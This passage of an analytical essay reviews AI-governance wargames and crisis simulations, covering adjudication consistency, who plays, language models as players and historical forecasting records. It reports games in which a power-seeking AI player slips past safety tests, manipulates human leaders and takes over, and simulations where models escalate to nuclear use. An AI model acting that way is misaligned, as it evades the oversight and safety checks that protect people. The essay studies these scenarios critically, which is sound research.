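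In one case, a player gave an action a 60 per cent chance of working and the die showed 10. The exercise's published rules set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. An AI judge free to choose its own target set it at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

Epstein had two AI models each judge the same actions twice. When the models started from the rulebook's target and could adjust the result, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed the second time, compared with 14 to 16 per cent when they set the target themselves. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279 because most of the changes cancelled out.

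An adjudicator's discretion can change who succeeds without making the game easier or harder overall. This is a serious problem in a race, where one successful theft may decide the ending. For example, suppose four teams submit two policy actions each in a turn of Intelligence Rising. If a second ruling would change each outcome with a probability of 15 per cent, there is a 27 per cent chance that all eight would stay the same. At 5 per cent, the chance is 66 per cent. Human facilitators may be more or less consistent than Epstein's AI judges, and the players in the experiment followed a script, so they could not react to a changed ruling. Rulings can also be consistent but wrong if the rulebook is bad.

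Limited time makes it harder for a facilitator to judge players' actions well. One participant in an AI Futures game wanted a faithful response to players' creative strategies but felt limited by the facilitator's quick, improvised rulings. This problem is likely to affect unusual plans most, because a facilitator can judge a cyberattack from many earlier examples but may have none for a new kind of treaty.

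The wargaming scholar Stephen Downes-Martin, whose work Epstein draws on, calls the adjudicator the "dominant player" and wants analysts to study adjudicators' behaviour as closely as that of players. Epstein suggests that organisers also publish the number of rulings behind each conclusion. One published finding from the exercise in the experiment was based on only 15 rulings, and the frequency of the event behind it changed every time the AI judges repeated the adjudication.

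### Ready-made options and a two-hour limit

RAND's ready-made courses of action push players towards the options on the list, even if the facilitator lets them suggest others. In the opening turn of Robot Insurgency, the government is already considering military action against states that may be responsible and a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents, so it is not surprising that players then discussed confronting China and locking down networks. A proposal not in the briefing would be better evidence of what officials would think of on their own, but a reader would need the original list to recognise one. Later groups may also have agreed more readily because Smith and colleagues had refined the list between runs.

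Leaving players without a list of options causes a different problem. Government teams in Intelligence Rising can propose almost anything, but often struggled to think of inventive or effective regulations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues take this as a reason for governments to consult outside experts early. It could also mean that two or three people with a few minutes to write a policy will choose something familiar. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into how to govern advanced AI, but they excluded the games that used it from their analysis. If government teams did much better with the tree, the earlier failures would be stronger evidence of a lack of suggestions than of how governments would act.

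The two-hour limit favours first reactions and general requests. With 13 players, each could speak for about nine minutes even if the briefings took no time. That is enough to ask for better tracing of cyberattacks, but not to work out which inspectors China would admit to which data centres. A real crisis meeting might be just as short, but a week passes between the two turns of Robot Insurgency. Real officials would spend that week checking evidence, consulting lawyers and calling foreign governments, while the players go straight to a new briefing.

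RAND accepts these limits so that busy people can attend without preparing and so that it can repeat an exercise with varied groups. The limits may matter little for training. The participant who complained about improvised rulings had played both an AI Futures game of more than six hours and a similar 90-minute game, and thought they had learned about as much from each. That doesn't show whether people would make the same decisions with more time, which RAND could test by giving a few groups a full day.

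### A cautious America and a cautious China

Two AI Futures games that put different governments in the cautious role are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The AI researcher Thomas Kwa played in both. The first used a scenario similar to "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents Plan A in *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction.

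In the Plan A game, the US leadership was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily. In the second game, "Optimal China", China's leaders were the worried and competent ones, and they considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The other human players acted roughly as the organisers expect their real counterparts to. China failed to get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

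Kwa attributes the difference to bargaining power. If talks failed in the Plan A game, the United States could fall back on racing, which it would probably win, though at some risk of an AI takeover. China therefore had good reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. In Optimal China, the United States was ahead in computing power and didn't much mind the risk, so China had little to offer it. Even Brazil, an economic partner of China, would not back China's counterproposal because it was afraid to oppose Washington.

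This explanation is plausible, and it means a designer can greatly affect how a game ends by choosing which government is worried. It also limits what the Plan A result can show, because that game assumed a US government determined to stop, which may be the hardest part, and then tested whether others would follow.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that China was in a difficult position but could have played more boldly, mainly by pressing for a deal early. He would like to run the game again to see whether China can win. If a bolder player could get a pause from the same starting position, the failure came partly from one person's tactics and not just from China's lack of leverage. Kokotajlo also has a point about timing, because this game, Optimal China, began nine months before superintelligence and left China little time to close the gap in computing power or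 win over other countries. A late start probably hurts China more than the United States, because Washington can restrain the leading companies directly while Beijing has to persuade someone else to restrain them.

One play of each game cannot separate these explanations. Even if a pause had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in both, one time in four it would succeed in the first game and fail in the second. The games may also have differed in more than which government was cautious. China wanted to prevent American dominance as well as extinction, which is harder than achieving a pause alone. The AI player's goals were also drawn at random, and could range from good to dangerous. In Optimal China the AI was strongly power-seeking, within some ethical limits, and American companies' safety tests missed this because they checked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour. If the draw had given the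 AI better goals, the humans might have survived without a pause.

The AIs were also very persuasive. They advised everyone important and exploited conflicts between humans. Kwa is not sure real systems will be as persuasive, so this assumption may have helped the AIs win regardless of what China did. A better comparison would use several groups for each version, give both cautious governments the same aims, and fix the AI's goals and persuasiveness in advance.

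### Telling a model from a bias

Designers can answer that many of these harsh rules reflect real conditions, and that a realistic rule is not a bias even if it reliably produces bad outcomes. Governments keep secrets, a few companies control most advanced AI, and American presidents face Congress and the courts. Teams could cooperate more easily if they could all see each other's research, but the game would be less realistic.

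This is a good defence of a rule when designers have evidence for the rule from outside the game. Plenty of evidence supports rules about secrecy and political opposition to nationalisation, and outsiders can check an assumed pace of AI progress against real systems. There is no comparable evidence for the rule that one unsafe system ruins everything.

When the evidence is consistent with several rules, designers can try more than one. If players still race when one safe system is enough to protect everybody, the rule about failures probably did not cause the racing. If they stop, any report of the game should mention the rule along with the finding. Gruetzemacher and colleagues made one informal comparison of this kind, between games run online and in person. Players in the same room were more engaged and creative, but the facilitators did not think this directly affected the stories that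 emerged.

Even an accurate rule can leave the players no influence on the outcome. If American courts really would block the nationalisation of an AI company and the facilitator rules accordingly, the game is realistic, but its outcome reflects only what the facilitator already knew. Epstein proposes a check for a similar problem in tests of AI systems, which is that organisers should show before any run that the alternative is available. In Intelligence Rising, a team about to deploy could always hold back, so the fact that none did is evidence about the players, although the victory conditions gave them a reason to go ahead. The final safety roll fails this check because teams could rarely avoid it, however well they had cooperated.

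## How well the players stand in for national leaders

Even under fair rules, an exercise can mislead if its players would choose differently than the people in power would in a real crisis. A student playing the president lacks the knowledge, ambitions and responsibility of someone who has won an election and commands an army. How much these differences matter depends on what a reader wants to learn from the exercise.

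### The players of Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort their 43 games by the type of group that played, and no government group appears on the list. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI. The other 38 were for existing groups: seven for think tanks or other non-governmental organisations, seven for university courses, six for student groups, six for training courses outside universities, four for AI companies, three for academic groups, two for insurance companies and three for "other" groups. Individual officials may have taken part in some of the games.

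The games at effective altruism conferences had 20 to 60 players each, while the others usually had eight to 12, so conference attendees made up between 18 and 50 per cent of all players but only 12 per cent of the games were held there. In the other games, members of an existing group played together, so many of them presumably knew one another. American and Chinese negotiators would not start with that advantage, so the games may make trust look easier to build than it would be.

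Twenty-one games were held in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, and seven across Belgium, Sweden, France and Singapore. The other eight were fully remote. Groups heard about the game by word of mouth, and the players tended to be young, well educated and affluent.

The players also knew far more about AI than most people do. Of the 43 games, at least 10 had a majority of players who worked in AI development or governance, and another 15 had a majority who were training to do so. A further 14 had at least a couple of players from either group. The facilitators think this made the games more realistic. It probably did for the company teams, since an AI researcher can play Alphabet quite plausibly, but presidents are rarely AI specialists, and most of their advisers aren't either.

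People who worry about AI are probably more willing than most officials to give up a lead for safety. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. The facilitators think this may reflect the players' own opinions or a cynical bid for influence. If these players were unusually cautious, it is more striking that none of their teams held back from deploying at the end.

The players could also bias the games toward conflict. Many of the same people believe that advanced AI will arrive soon and give its owner enormous power, which is a reason to race and even to attack a rival who is ahead. An official who thinks of AI as an ordinary technology may see no need to sign a treaty or sabotage a data centre. The games therefore probably exaggerate how much governments would do about AI, whether they cooperate or fight.

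### Officials and analysts

RAND's exercises include more people from government, but not in every session. Smith and colleagues list the players in each of the four Robot Insurgency runs.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
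| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Seventeen of the 50 players (34 per cent) were current or former officials, and 11 of them played in the same run. Only six of the 39 players in the other three runs had worked in government. A finding from "all four runs" therefore comes from one group of officials and three groups made up mostly of analysts.

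RAND chose the officials well for a discussion of national security. They included former deputy secretaries, political appointees from several administrations, current civil servants and some military officers. RAND invited people from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. It began with offices that deal with AI policy, then added agencies whose work AGI might affect, people other invitees recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI.

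That is a sensible way to find useful participants, but it favours officials who already take the subject seriously. In a real crisis, the President would have to rely on whoever held each office at the time. A treasury secretary who had never thought about escaped AI agents might spend the first meeting asking whether the story was true. No one in these runs played the President, who might have ignored the committee's advice.

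Differences in who played allow a rough comparison between officials and analysts. Players raised the same main issues in the run with 11 officials as in the run with one official and nine junior analysts, including tracing the attack and working with China. Analysts may be good enough stand-ins for finding out what officials would need to know, although both groups had heard much the same briefing. It is harder to tell whether they would give the same advice, because Smith and colleagues do not separate the officials' recommendations from the analysts'. Notetakers could easily record each speaker's background to allow that comparison.

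The three European cabinet exercises used officials as players most consistently, while the Intelligence Rising session in Paris and the Ottawa workshop mixed current or former officials with AI researchers and others. These differences make it risky to combine the results. If European officials asked for better information while players in Paris raced to build AGI, the cause could be the players, the rules or the rival teams, which only the Paris game had.

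### Westerners playing China

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that many of their mostly Western players were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that it is "not clear that confidence is correlated with accurate portrayals". For the same reason, the players' growing confidence in all the roles over the four years is not evidence that they played them better.

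When an election in the game changed the party in power, American players struggled to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one, though they had presumably followed both parties in the news for years. They know much less about how China's leaders argue in private, so they are likely to portray them less well. But the switch may have been hard partly because it was quick, and a player who represents China throughout has more time to settle into the role.

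Players who know little about a government tend to fill the gaps with their own opinions. This could help explain why China so often appears as the more careful and reliable power in Intelligence Rising. A player who cares about AI safety may readily assume that a government they have never seen at work shares that concern, while years of news coverage make it harder to imagine a patient and consistent White House.

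*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game held at George Mason University in December 2023, whose main result is complicated by what analysts call "mirror imaging", the assumption that an opponent thinks as you do. Two versions of a senior American security committee, one made up of people and the other played entirely by the language model GPT-4, faced the same crisis in the Taiwan Strait. American staff at the university's National Security Institute played China against each committee separately. They backed down against the human committee, which had made threats and escorted ships through a Chinese blockade. Against GPT-4, which tried to calm the crisis, they attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan.

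The game shows that firmness impressed a few Americans playing China, but not that it would deter China itself. Jaffer and Jones raise the possibility of mirror imaging. They also acknowledge that the China team was not fully separated from the human committee's conversations, so its members may have reacted to things that Beijing would never have heard.

Running more games does not correct errors of this kind. Suppose that the United States would sign a treaty in 50 per cent of crises and China in 20 per cent, and that the two decisions are independent, so both would sign in 10 per cent. If the American players are accurate but the people playing China sign 60 per cent of the time, 30 per cent of runs will produce a treaty. A hundred more runs with similar players would narrow the margin of error around 30 per cent without moving the estimate towards 10 per cent.

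The obvious remedy is to have Chinese people play China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like to compare their results with those of games run by other teams in other parts of the world. Scholars and retired officials from both countries could play in an unofficial dialogue, where their moves wouldn't commit their governments. They might still be guarded in front of each other, but organisers could reduce this by also running the game separately in each country, with local players in every role. If Chinese players portrayed China as more suspicious of an American offer than American players did, researchers could use the difference as a rough guide to correcting the results of Western games.

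### What expertise seems to change

The AI exercises offer only scattered evidence on whether experts choose differently from novices. In Intelligence Rising, players with a technical background often concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to regulation and markets. Later groups knew more about AI risk, and their games focused more on racing and the difficulty of cooperating. But these players had also seen the release of ChatGPT and the public debate that followed, so expertise may not have caused the whole change. A proper test would run the same game in the same month with separate groups of officials, AI researchers and students.

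The best data on experts come from the Hoover Institution's game about an AI-enabled weapon. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports on 48 teams made up of 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academic work on security. The players came from many countries, although the sample leaned towards an American perspective.

The game is set in 2026. A US aircraft carrier and its escorts face a large number of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advises the President, whose priorities are, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. In the first move, the team recommends rules for using the new weapon. The researchers randomly told some teams that the weapon was very accurate and others that it was not, and they varied how well the crew had trained.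 In the second move, the President has used the weapon, whatever the team advised, and it has killed Chinese militia members by mistake. China then follows a script in which it either seeks escalation or tries to preserve the status quo, so nobody plays China.

China's behaviour affected what the experts chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically significant effect. The accuracy result is surprising, because a commander ought to care whether a weapon hits its target. The experts may have distrusted the stated accuracy, which would fit the later finding from the Hoover games that people hedge when they adopt AI. The experiment could also have missed a real effect. If the teams were evenly split, about 24 heard that the weapon was accurate and 24 that it was not. With groups that small, a difference in how often teams chose an action would have to be about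 28 percentage points to be statistically significant, assuming half the teams normally choose it.

The experts were fairly consistent from one move to the next. Those who took aggressive actions in the first move had a 94 per cent chance of doing so in the second, compared with 65 per cent for those who took de-escalatory ones. Part of a team's behaviour therefore seems to come from the people in it. This is a reason for caution about any exercise run only once, because a single hawkish group can make a scenario look much more dangerous than it would with other players.

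### Language models as players

Some researchers have replaced the human players with language models, which can play a crisis thousands of times. Replacing people with computers is an old idea. According to Lamparth and colleagues, when the US military first tried computer models as players, the games became more "rational" but involved more use of nuclear weapons. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models act as whole nations in simulated crises and scored how far each one escalated. They found that models acting on their own could fall into arms races and escalate. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts their method to study legal and moral harm.

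That study could not show whether people would have done the same. To find out, Lamparth and colleagues gave the Hoover game to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o as well as to the experts. Each model received descriptions of six imaginary players, wrote out their discussion and chose their actions. Each model played 80 games in each version of the experiment.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models did not behave more like the experts. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. GPT-3.5 was the most likely of the three to fire at the Chinese vessels.

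Unlike real teams, the imaginary teams' members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions told them to debate. Lamparth and colleagues call the result a "farcical harmony". Describing all the members as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no statistically significant difference to the teams' actions, so a researcher could not have used these models to learn how hawkish and dovish cabinets would differ.

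Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, got a different result. In their simulation, models play the leaders of two invented countries that both claim the same province, and a model also decides what happens. When both leaders were doves, armed conflict broke out in one of 20 runs. It broke out in four when one leader was a hawk, and in 14 when both were. The increase from one to four could easily be chance, unlike the increase from one to 14.

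The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Lamparth and colleagues described what kind of people the players were, whereas Hogan and Brennen gave each leader a goal, such as preserving the country's sovereignty even if that required starting a war. A model that then starts a war has mostly followed an instruction. Real leaders do not provide a list of their priorities, so the researcher has to write one, and the simulation then shows what follows from the researcher's own opinion of those leaders.

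Models are not always more aggressive than people. In the George Mason game, which used a modified version of a Hoover scenario, GPT-4 was much more cautious than the human committee. It stressed high-level diplomacy, while the people threatened force, launched cyber operations and imposed wider sanctions. That was one game with one human team, and the players suspected that the model's safeguards had restrained it.

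Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, tested six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, on four simulations that graduate students in the United States had already played. One simulation was about tension between the United States, China and Taiwan. Each group of students represented one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round from a short list. The models matched the students' choices in 25 to 54 per cent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second.

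Each list had three to six options, so choosing at random would match the students' choice 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The best models clearly beat that in the first round, but none was clearly better than chance in the second. The second round required responding to earlier events, which is what a crisis exercise depends on. The students are an imperfect standard, however, because the number of choices implies that roughly one group played each role, and two groups playing the same role might not have agreed with each other much more often.

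### Nuclear crises between models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set models against one another, with no human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of its rivals and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. Actions at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating by accident.

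At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of the games escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two games an accident escalated a lesser attack by GPT-5.2 to that level. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices.

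Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Without a time limit, GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. Payne points out that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

The game that produced these alarming numbers rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A losing side that made a concession would usually have moved closer to defeat. An all-out nuclear attack counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched one in the same turn, so a state that attacked alone could win, which no real president could expect.

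Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. The scoring is a simpler explanation, but only a partial one, since GPT-5.2 showed restraint in the open-ended games even while losing under the same rules. To separate the models' tendencies from the effect of the rules, Payne would need people to play the same game. If students or retired officers also used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, the models' behavior would be weak evidence about AI.

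The study is more informative about differences between the models, because they all played under the same rules. When Claude played a copy of itself, nuclear weapons were used by the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh. GPT-5.2's game against a copy of itself lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Each of these was a single game, and newer models have since replaced both systems. Still, when one model represents "a national leader", the choice of model is likely to affect the result.

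### States that take advice from models

A model that is a poor substitute for a president could still be a realistic adviser to one. A researcher studying how leaders behave needs the model to resemble a person, but one studying what advice a government might receive needs it to resemble the system that government actually uses, with the same version, instructions, safeguards and information. A foreign ministry that consulted GPT-5.2 during a crisis would get that model's advice, even if it differed from what a diplomat would say.

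The state's behaviour would then depend on how often officials followed the advice. Suppose that officials on their own would escalate in a share *a* of crises, that the model recommends escalation in a share *m*, and that officials simply do what the model recommends in a share *w*, whatever the crisis. The state escalates in a share of crises equal to

(1 − *w*) × *a* + *w* × *m*.

If a government would escalate in 20 per cent of crises on its own judgement and a model would recommend escalation in 80 per cent, a government that defers to the model in one crisis out of 10 escalates 26 per cent of the time. If it defers in half of them, it escalates 50 per cent of the time. Games between models can help to estimate how often a model would recommend escalation, but not how often a government would defer to it. They also leave out officials who read the recommendation, disagree and contact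 someone else.

Small changes in the briefing can alter a model's advice. When Lamparth and colleagues added the President's three priorities to GPT-3.5's instructions, the model fired at Chinese vessels more often, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. GPT-5.2's record under deadlines also suggests that an aide who wrote that the government had to act by midnight might receive much more aggressive advice than one who left the deadline out. A faction that wanted war could keep rephrasing the question until the model recommended it.

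A model's explanation may also make its advice look milder than it is. In the simulations by Solopova and colleagues, every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, but the explanations mostly stressed stability, coordination and reducing risk. A minister who read the explanation but only skimmed the recommendation could underestimate how far the government was about to escalate.

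The George Mason game hints at how people would use such an adviser. GPT-4 produced several ideas that the human committee had not considered, including plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid and a campaign to win public support. Committee members said afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had raised them during the game. They might have been less receptive to GPT-4's advice to avoid confrontation, which went against what they were already doing. GPT-4 also did not answer some questions, and in a crisis officials might soon stop consulting an adviser that failed to answer them.

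Researchers could measure directly how consulting a model affects officials' decisions by giving one to some teams and not to others. Hogan and Brennen's software already lets a human leader work with a staff of AI assistants, each with a different outlook. The organisers could ask each team for a provisional decision before showing it the model's advice, to find out whether officials defer to the model or only use it to justify what they had already decided.

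## How past exercises compare with what states went on to do

Giving an AI adviser to some teams and not to others can show what the adviser changes, but not whether either group chose as a real government would. Testing that requires a real decision to compare with the players' choices. For labour and business disputes, experimenters can use a finished case and hide the outcome from the players. For wars and nuclear crises they have only the historical record, and for advanced AI they have a handful of events from 2026.

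### Experiments with real disputes

In 1999 New Zealand's government split its state electricity generator into three. To learn how the new market would behave, executives at Contact Energy, a private competitor, played the managers of the generating companies in simulated trading sessions. The way they played contradicted their beliefs about the market, and they ignored the results. Contact's electricity trading manager later admitted that the role play had "already foretold the future".

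In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Kesten Green (2002) tells this story to introduce a proper test. He used six real conflicts in which a few people with much at stake had to make a decision. In three of them, nurses were on strike over pay, American football players and team owners were arguing over revenue, and artists were protesting to a government about financial support. The other three concerned a proposal for commercial cooperation from the Philco Corporation, an investment decision at British Steel, and a drug company's decision about a product called Panalba.

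Green compared three methods of forecasting decisions in real conflicts. People using unaided judgement read a description of a conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same by email and could use any approach they liked. Role-players, mostly students, each read one role and then the description, before acting out the conflict in groups, usually for an hour or less. A forecast counted as correct if it matched what the real parties had decided. 290 people made 207 unaided forecasts, 21 game theorists made 99, and 933 role-players produced 158.

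| Correct forecasts (per cent) | Random guess | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Philco proposal | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| Football pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| British Steel investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Panalba | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

Scott Armstrong and colleagues had collected three-quarters of the role-play forecasts in earlier research. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* reports an even wider gap for five actual situations, in which 56 per cent of 143 role-play predictions were correct, compared with 16 per cent of 172 unaided expert opinions.

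Role-players beat unaided judges in all six of Green's conflicts. If the methods were equally good, that would happen by luck about one time in 64. The game theorists' small advantage over guessing came entirely from Panalba, an unusual case because all the role-players sat on the same company board and nobody played the customers or the regulator. *Assessing Game Theory* (Armstrong 2002) reports that in the cases where people with conflicting roles dealt with one another, role-players were right 61 per cent of the time, while game theorists, at 28 per cent, did no better than chance.

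Panalba is still mildly encouraging for RAND's seminars, where everyone advises one government. The people who played the board were right more than twice as often as unaided judges, so acting out one side's meeting can apparently help forecast what that side will decide. But the game theorists did even better without a meeting. The board followed its own interests, so anyone who assumed it would do that could probably have guessed the decision.

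A follow-up study, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), raised the number of conflicts to eight, five of them from the earlier research. It found that role-players were right 62 per cent of the time, game theorists 31 per cent and students using unaided judgement 32 per cent.

Careful casting made little difference. In eight of the British Steel groups, Green gave the leading roles to students who considered themselves natural leaders or good at quantitative analysis. Five of those groups were right, and so were five of the nine that he cast at random. Ten people with relevant experience, including union negotiators and professional mediators, played the nurses' dispute in two groups. Neither group reached an agreement in an hour and a half, although both picked the real outcome when Green asked how the talks would have ended.

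Each conflict had only three to six possible decisions to choose from, and role-players had to match whatever they had agreed to one of them. All these accuracy figures would surely have been lower if the questions had been open-ended. The short list does not explain why role-players did better than the other forecasters, because everyone chose from the same options.

Another objection is that these were past cases in disguise. Someone who writes a case description knowing how the dispute ended may emphasise the facts that turned out to matter, and players who bargain over those facts for an hour may get more from the hints than someone who reads them once. The football case is the best answer to this objection, because Armstrong based its description on magazine articles published before negotiations began, and role-players still did more than twice as well as unaided judges. Players seem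 to have rarely recognised the cases. One British Steel player did, but could not remember the decision.

The small number of conflicts is a harder problem. Panalba accounted for 83 of the 158 role plays, and repeating one case that often provides very little evidence about other cases. Accuracy also varied widely. Role-players did worst on the artists' protest, the only one of the six conflicts in which a government was one of the opposing sides. They correctly forecast that the government would give in to the artists' demands in 29 per cent of runs, though nearly all the other runs ended in something similar.

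### From a nurses' strike to an AI crisis

An American–Chinese race to build AGI resembles Green's conflicts in some ways. A few decision makers have a great deal at stake, and two conflicting parties are responding to large changes, which is when Armstrong's research found that role play forecasts best. But Knowledge at Wharton, where Armstrong summarised the experiments, describes the cases as labour, commercial and civil disputes, and none was a contest between armed states.

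Green's players also worked from a description of something that had really happened. The designers of an AI exercise have to invent the situation, so the players may choose exactly as leaders would and still give a bad forecast because the crisis never takes that form. Suppose a scenario has a 30 per cent chance of being right about everything that matters to the decision. If players are right 64 per cent of the time when it is, and 27 per cent of the time when it isn't, their overall accuracy is

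0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.38.

Most of the advantage over guessing is gone. A game with several turns also has to match reality over a series of decisions. If each of four decisions independently had a 64 per cent chance of matching, the whole sequence would match only 17 per cent of the time.

Parson recommends role play for problems where nobody has a good list of the available choices, but Green tested it on problems where somebody had already written one. Green's experiments support using role play to predict which of several known outcomes will occur, such as whether Beijing would accept, reject or amend a specific inspection proposal. They provide much less evidence about whether players would think of the proposal that ends the crisis.

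### The Sigma games on Vietnam

The Pentagon's Joint Staff ran the Sigma games in the 1960s to explore the growing conflict in Vietnam. Players included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and the generals Curtis LeMay and Earle Wheeler. The archive entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* (1964) describes a game held from 6 to 9 April 1964 to test America's proposed strategies in an escalating war. It had three teams of about 15 people, two moves and free adjudication.

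*1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985), a Los Angeles Times article, describes one of the 1964 games, drawing on the account of Robert Johnson, the State Department official who ran the study it was part of. Officials wanted to know whether bombing North Vietnam would persuade its leaders to stop fighting. General Earle Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam, which responded by sending more troops into the South. The game ended with the Americans still bombing and South Vietnam in a worse position than ever. A few months later the United States began sustained bombing. Hanoi did not give in, and Saigon fell a decade later.

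The Hoover Institution, which holds documents from six of the games, says they also correctly forecast the dates when the bombing started and marines landed at Da Nang, the need for as many as 500,000 American troops, and the discontent at home. Such matches are easy to find once you know how the war went. Sigma II-64, played in September 1964, had marines going to Da Nang on 26 February 1965, and they actually landed on 8 March. But the organisers had put the deployment in the opening scenario, before any player made a move. The date is therefore evidence of what Pentagon planners expected, and the Pentagon was also planning the real war.

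Other supposed matches are less exact. In the game, American players mined Haiphong harbour in the spring of 1965, but the United States did not mine it until 1972. An American battalion in the game also suffered heavy losses near Tchepone in Laos, which admirers have compared with South Vietnamese losses there in 1971. They seldom discuss the ending of Sigma II-64, in which the United States attacked targets in China and confronted a Chinese division in Laos, neither of which happened in the real war.

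A long game will match some later events by luck. If it contains 50 distinct events and each has a 10 per cent chance of resembling something in the following decade, about five will seem to come true, and the chance that none will is half of one per cent. A fair count of the matches would also report the other 45 or so events, which did not come true.

The finding about bombing is much better evidence than any of these details. Officials had set the question beforehand, so nobody had to search the records for the answer afterwards. The answer came from the moves of the team playing North Vietnam, and it contradicted the policy the government was about to adopt.

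It is less clear that predicting Hanoi's response required a game. Johnson's committee had doubted from the start that bombing would work, and the wider study warned of serious political trouble at home. RAND researchers who interviewed nearly 150 captured Viet Cong fighters and defectors concluded that the enemy was highly motivated. The Sigma players forecast Hanoi's response better than the officials who chose to bomb, but perhaps no better than the analysts those officials ignored.

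President Lyndon Johnson's advisers went ahead anyway. They felt they had no alternative, since a negotiated settlement would very probably have led to an early Communist takeover. Mark Moyar, a military historian, argues that Johnson expected the war to be awful but thought losing South Vietnam would be worse. Exercises with catastrophic endings may therefore fail to persuade governments to stop racing for AGI, because a leader can believe the forecast and still prefer the race to the alternative.

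Schneider has said the games predicted the future, but also warned a Hoover audience against judging a game by whether its forecast came true. Schneider values the old records for what they reveal about the players' reasoning and beliefs. The warning is sensible for a single game, which can be right by luck. But people who want to use games for forecasting need a record of how often the games were right and wrong, and nobody seems to have compiled one for Sigma.

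### Nuclear restraint in American wargames

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) comes closer to a systematic record. Pauly used declassified files to study why senior American officials decided against nuclear attacks in wargames. According to Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, the study covers 26 political-military games from 1958 to 1972, against both nuclear and non-nuclear opponents. Pauly searched the records for five kinds of argument. Players cited deterrence, mainly the fear of retaliation, in 12 games, the weapons' lack of practical use in nine, damage to reputation in eight, ethics in three, and the importance of precedent in one.

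Real leaders have also refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945, as the players did. This is weak evidence that games can forecast behavior, because anyone who predicted restraint in every crisis would have been right every time. The players' reasons are more useful, because governments keep their real nuclear discussions secret but have released many records of hypothetical ones. John McNaughton, a Pentagon aide, could compare the two kinds of discussion directly because he had played in Thomas Schelling's games a few months before the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, he remarked on how realistic the games had been.

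Pauly worked from a set of games rather than picking out a few that resembled history, which largely avoids the problem with Sigma. But Ludvik considers roughly a quarter of the coding decisions debatable, and complains that most scenarios get only a few words of description. One is labelled only a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, it is unsurprising that the players did not use nuclear weapons.

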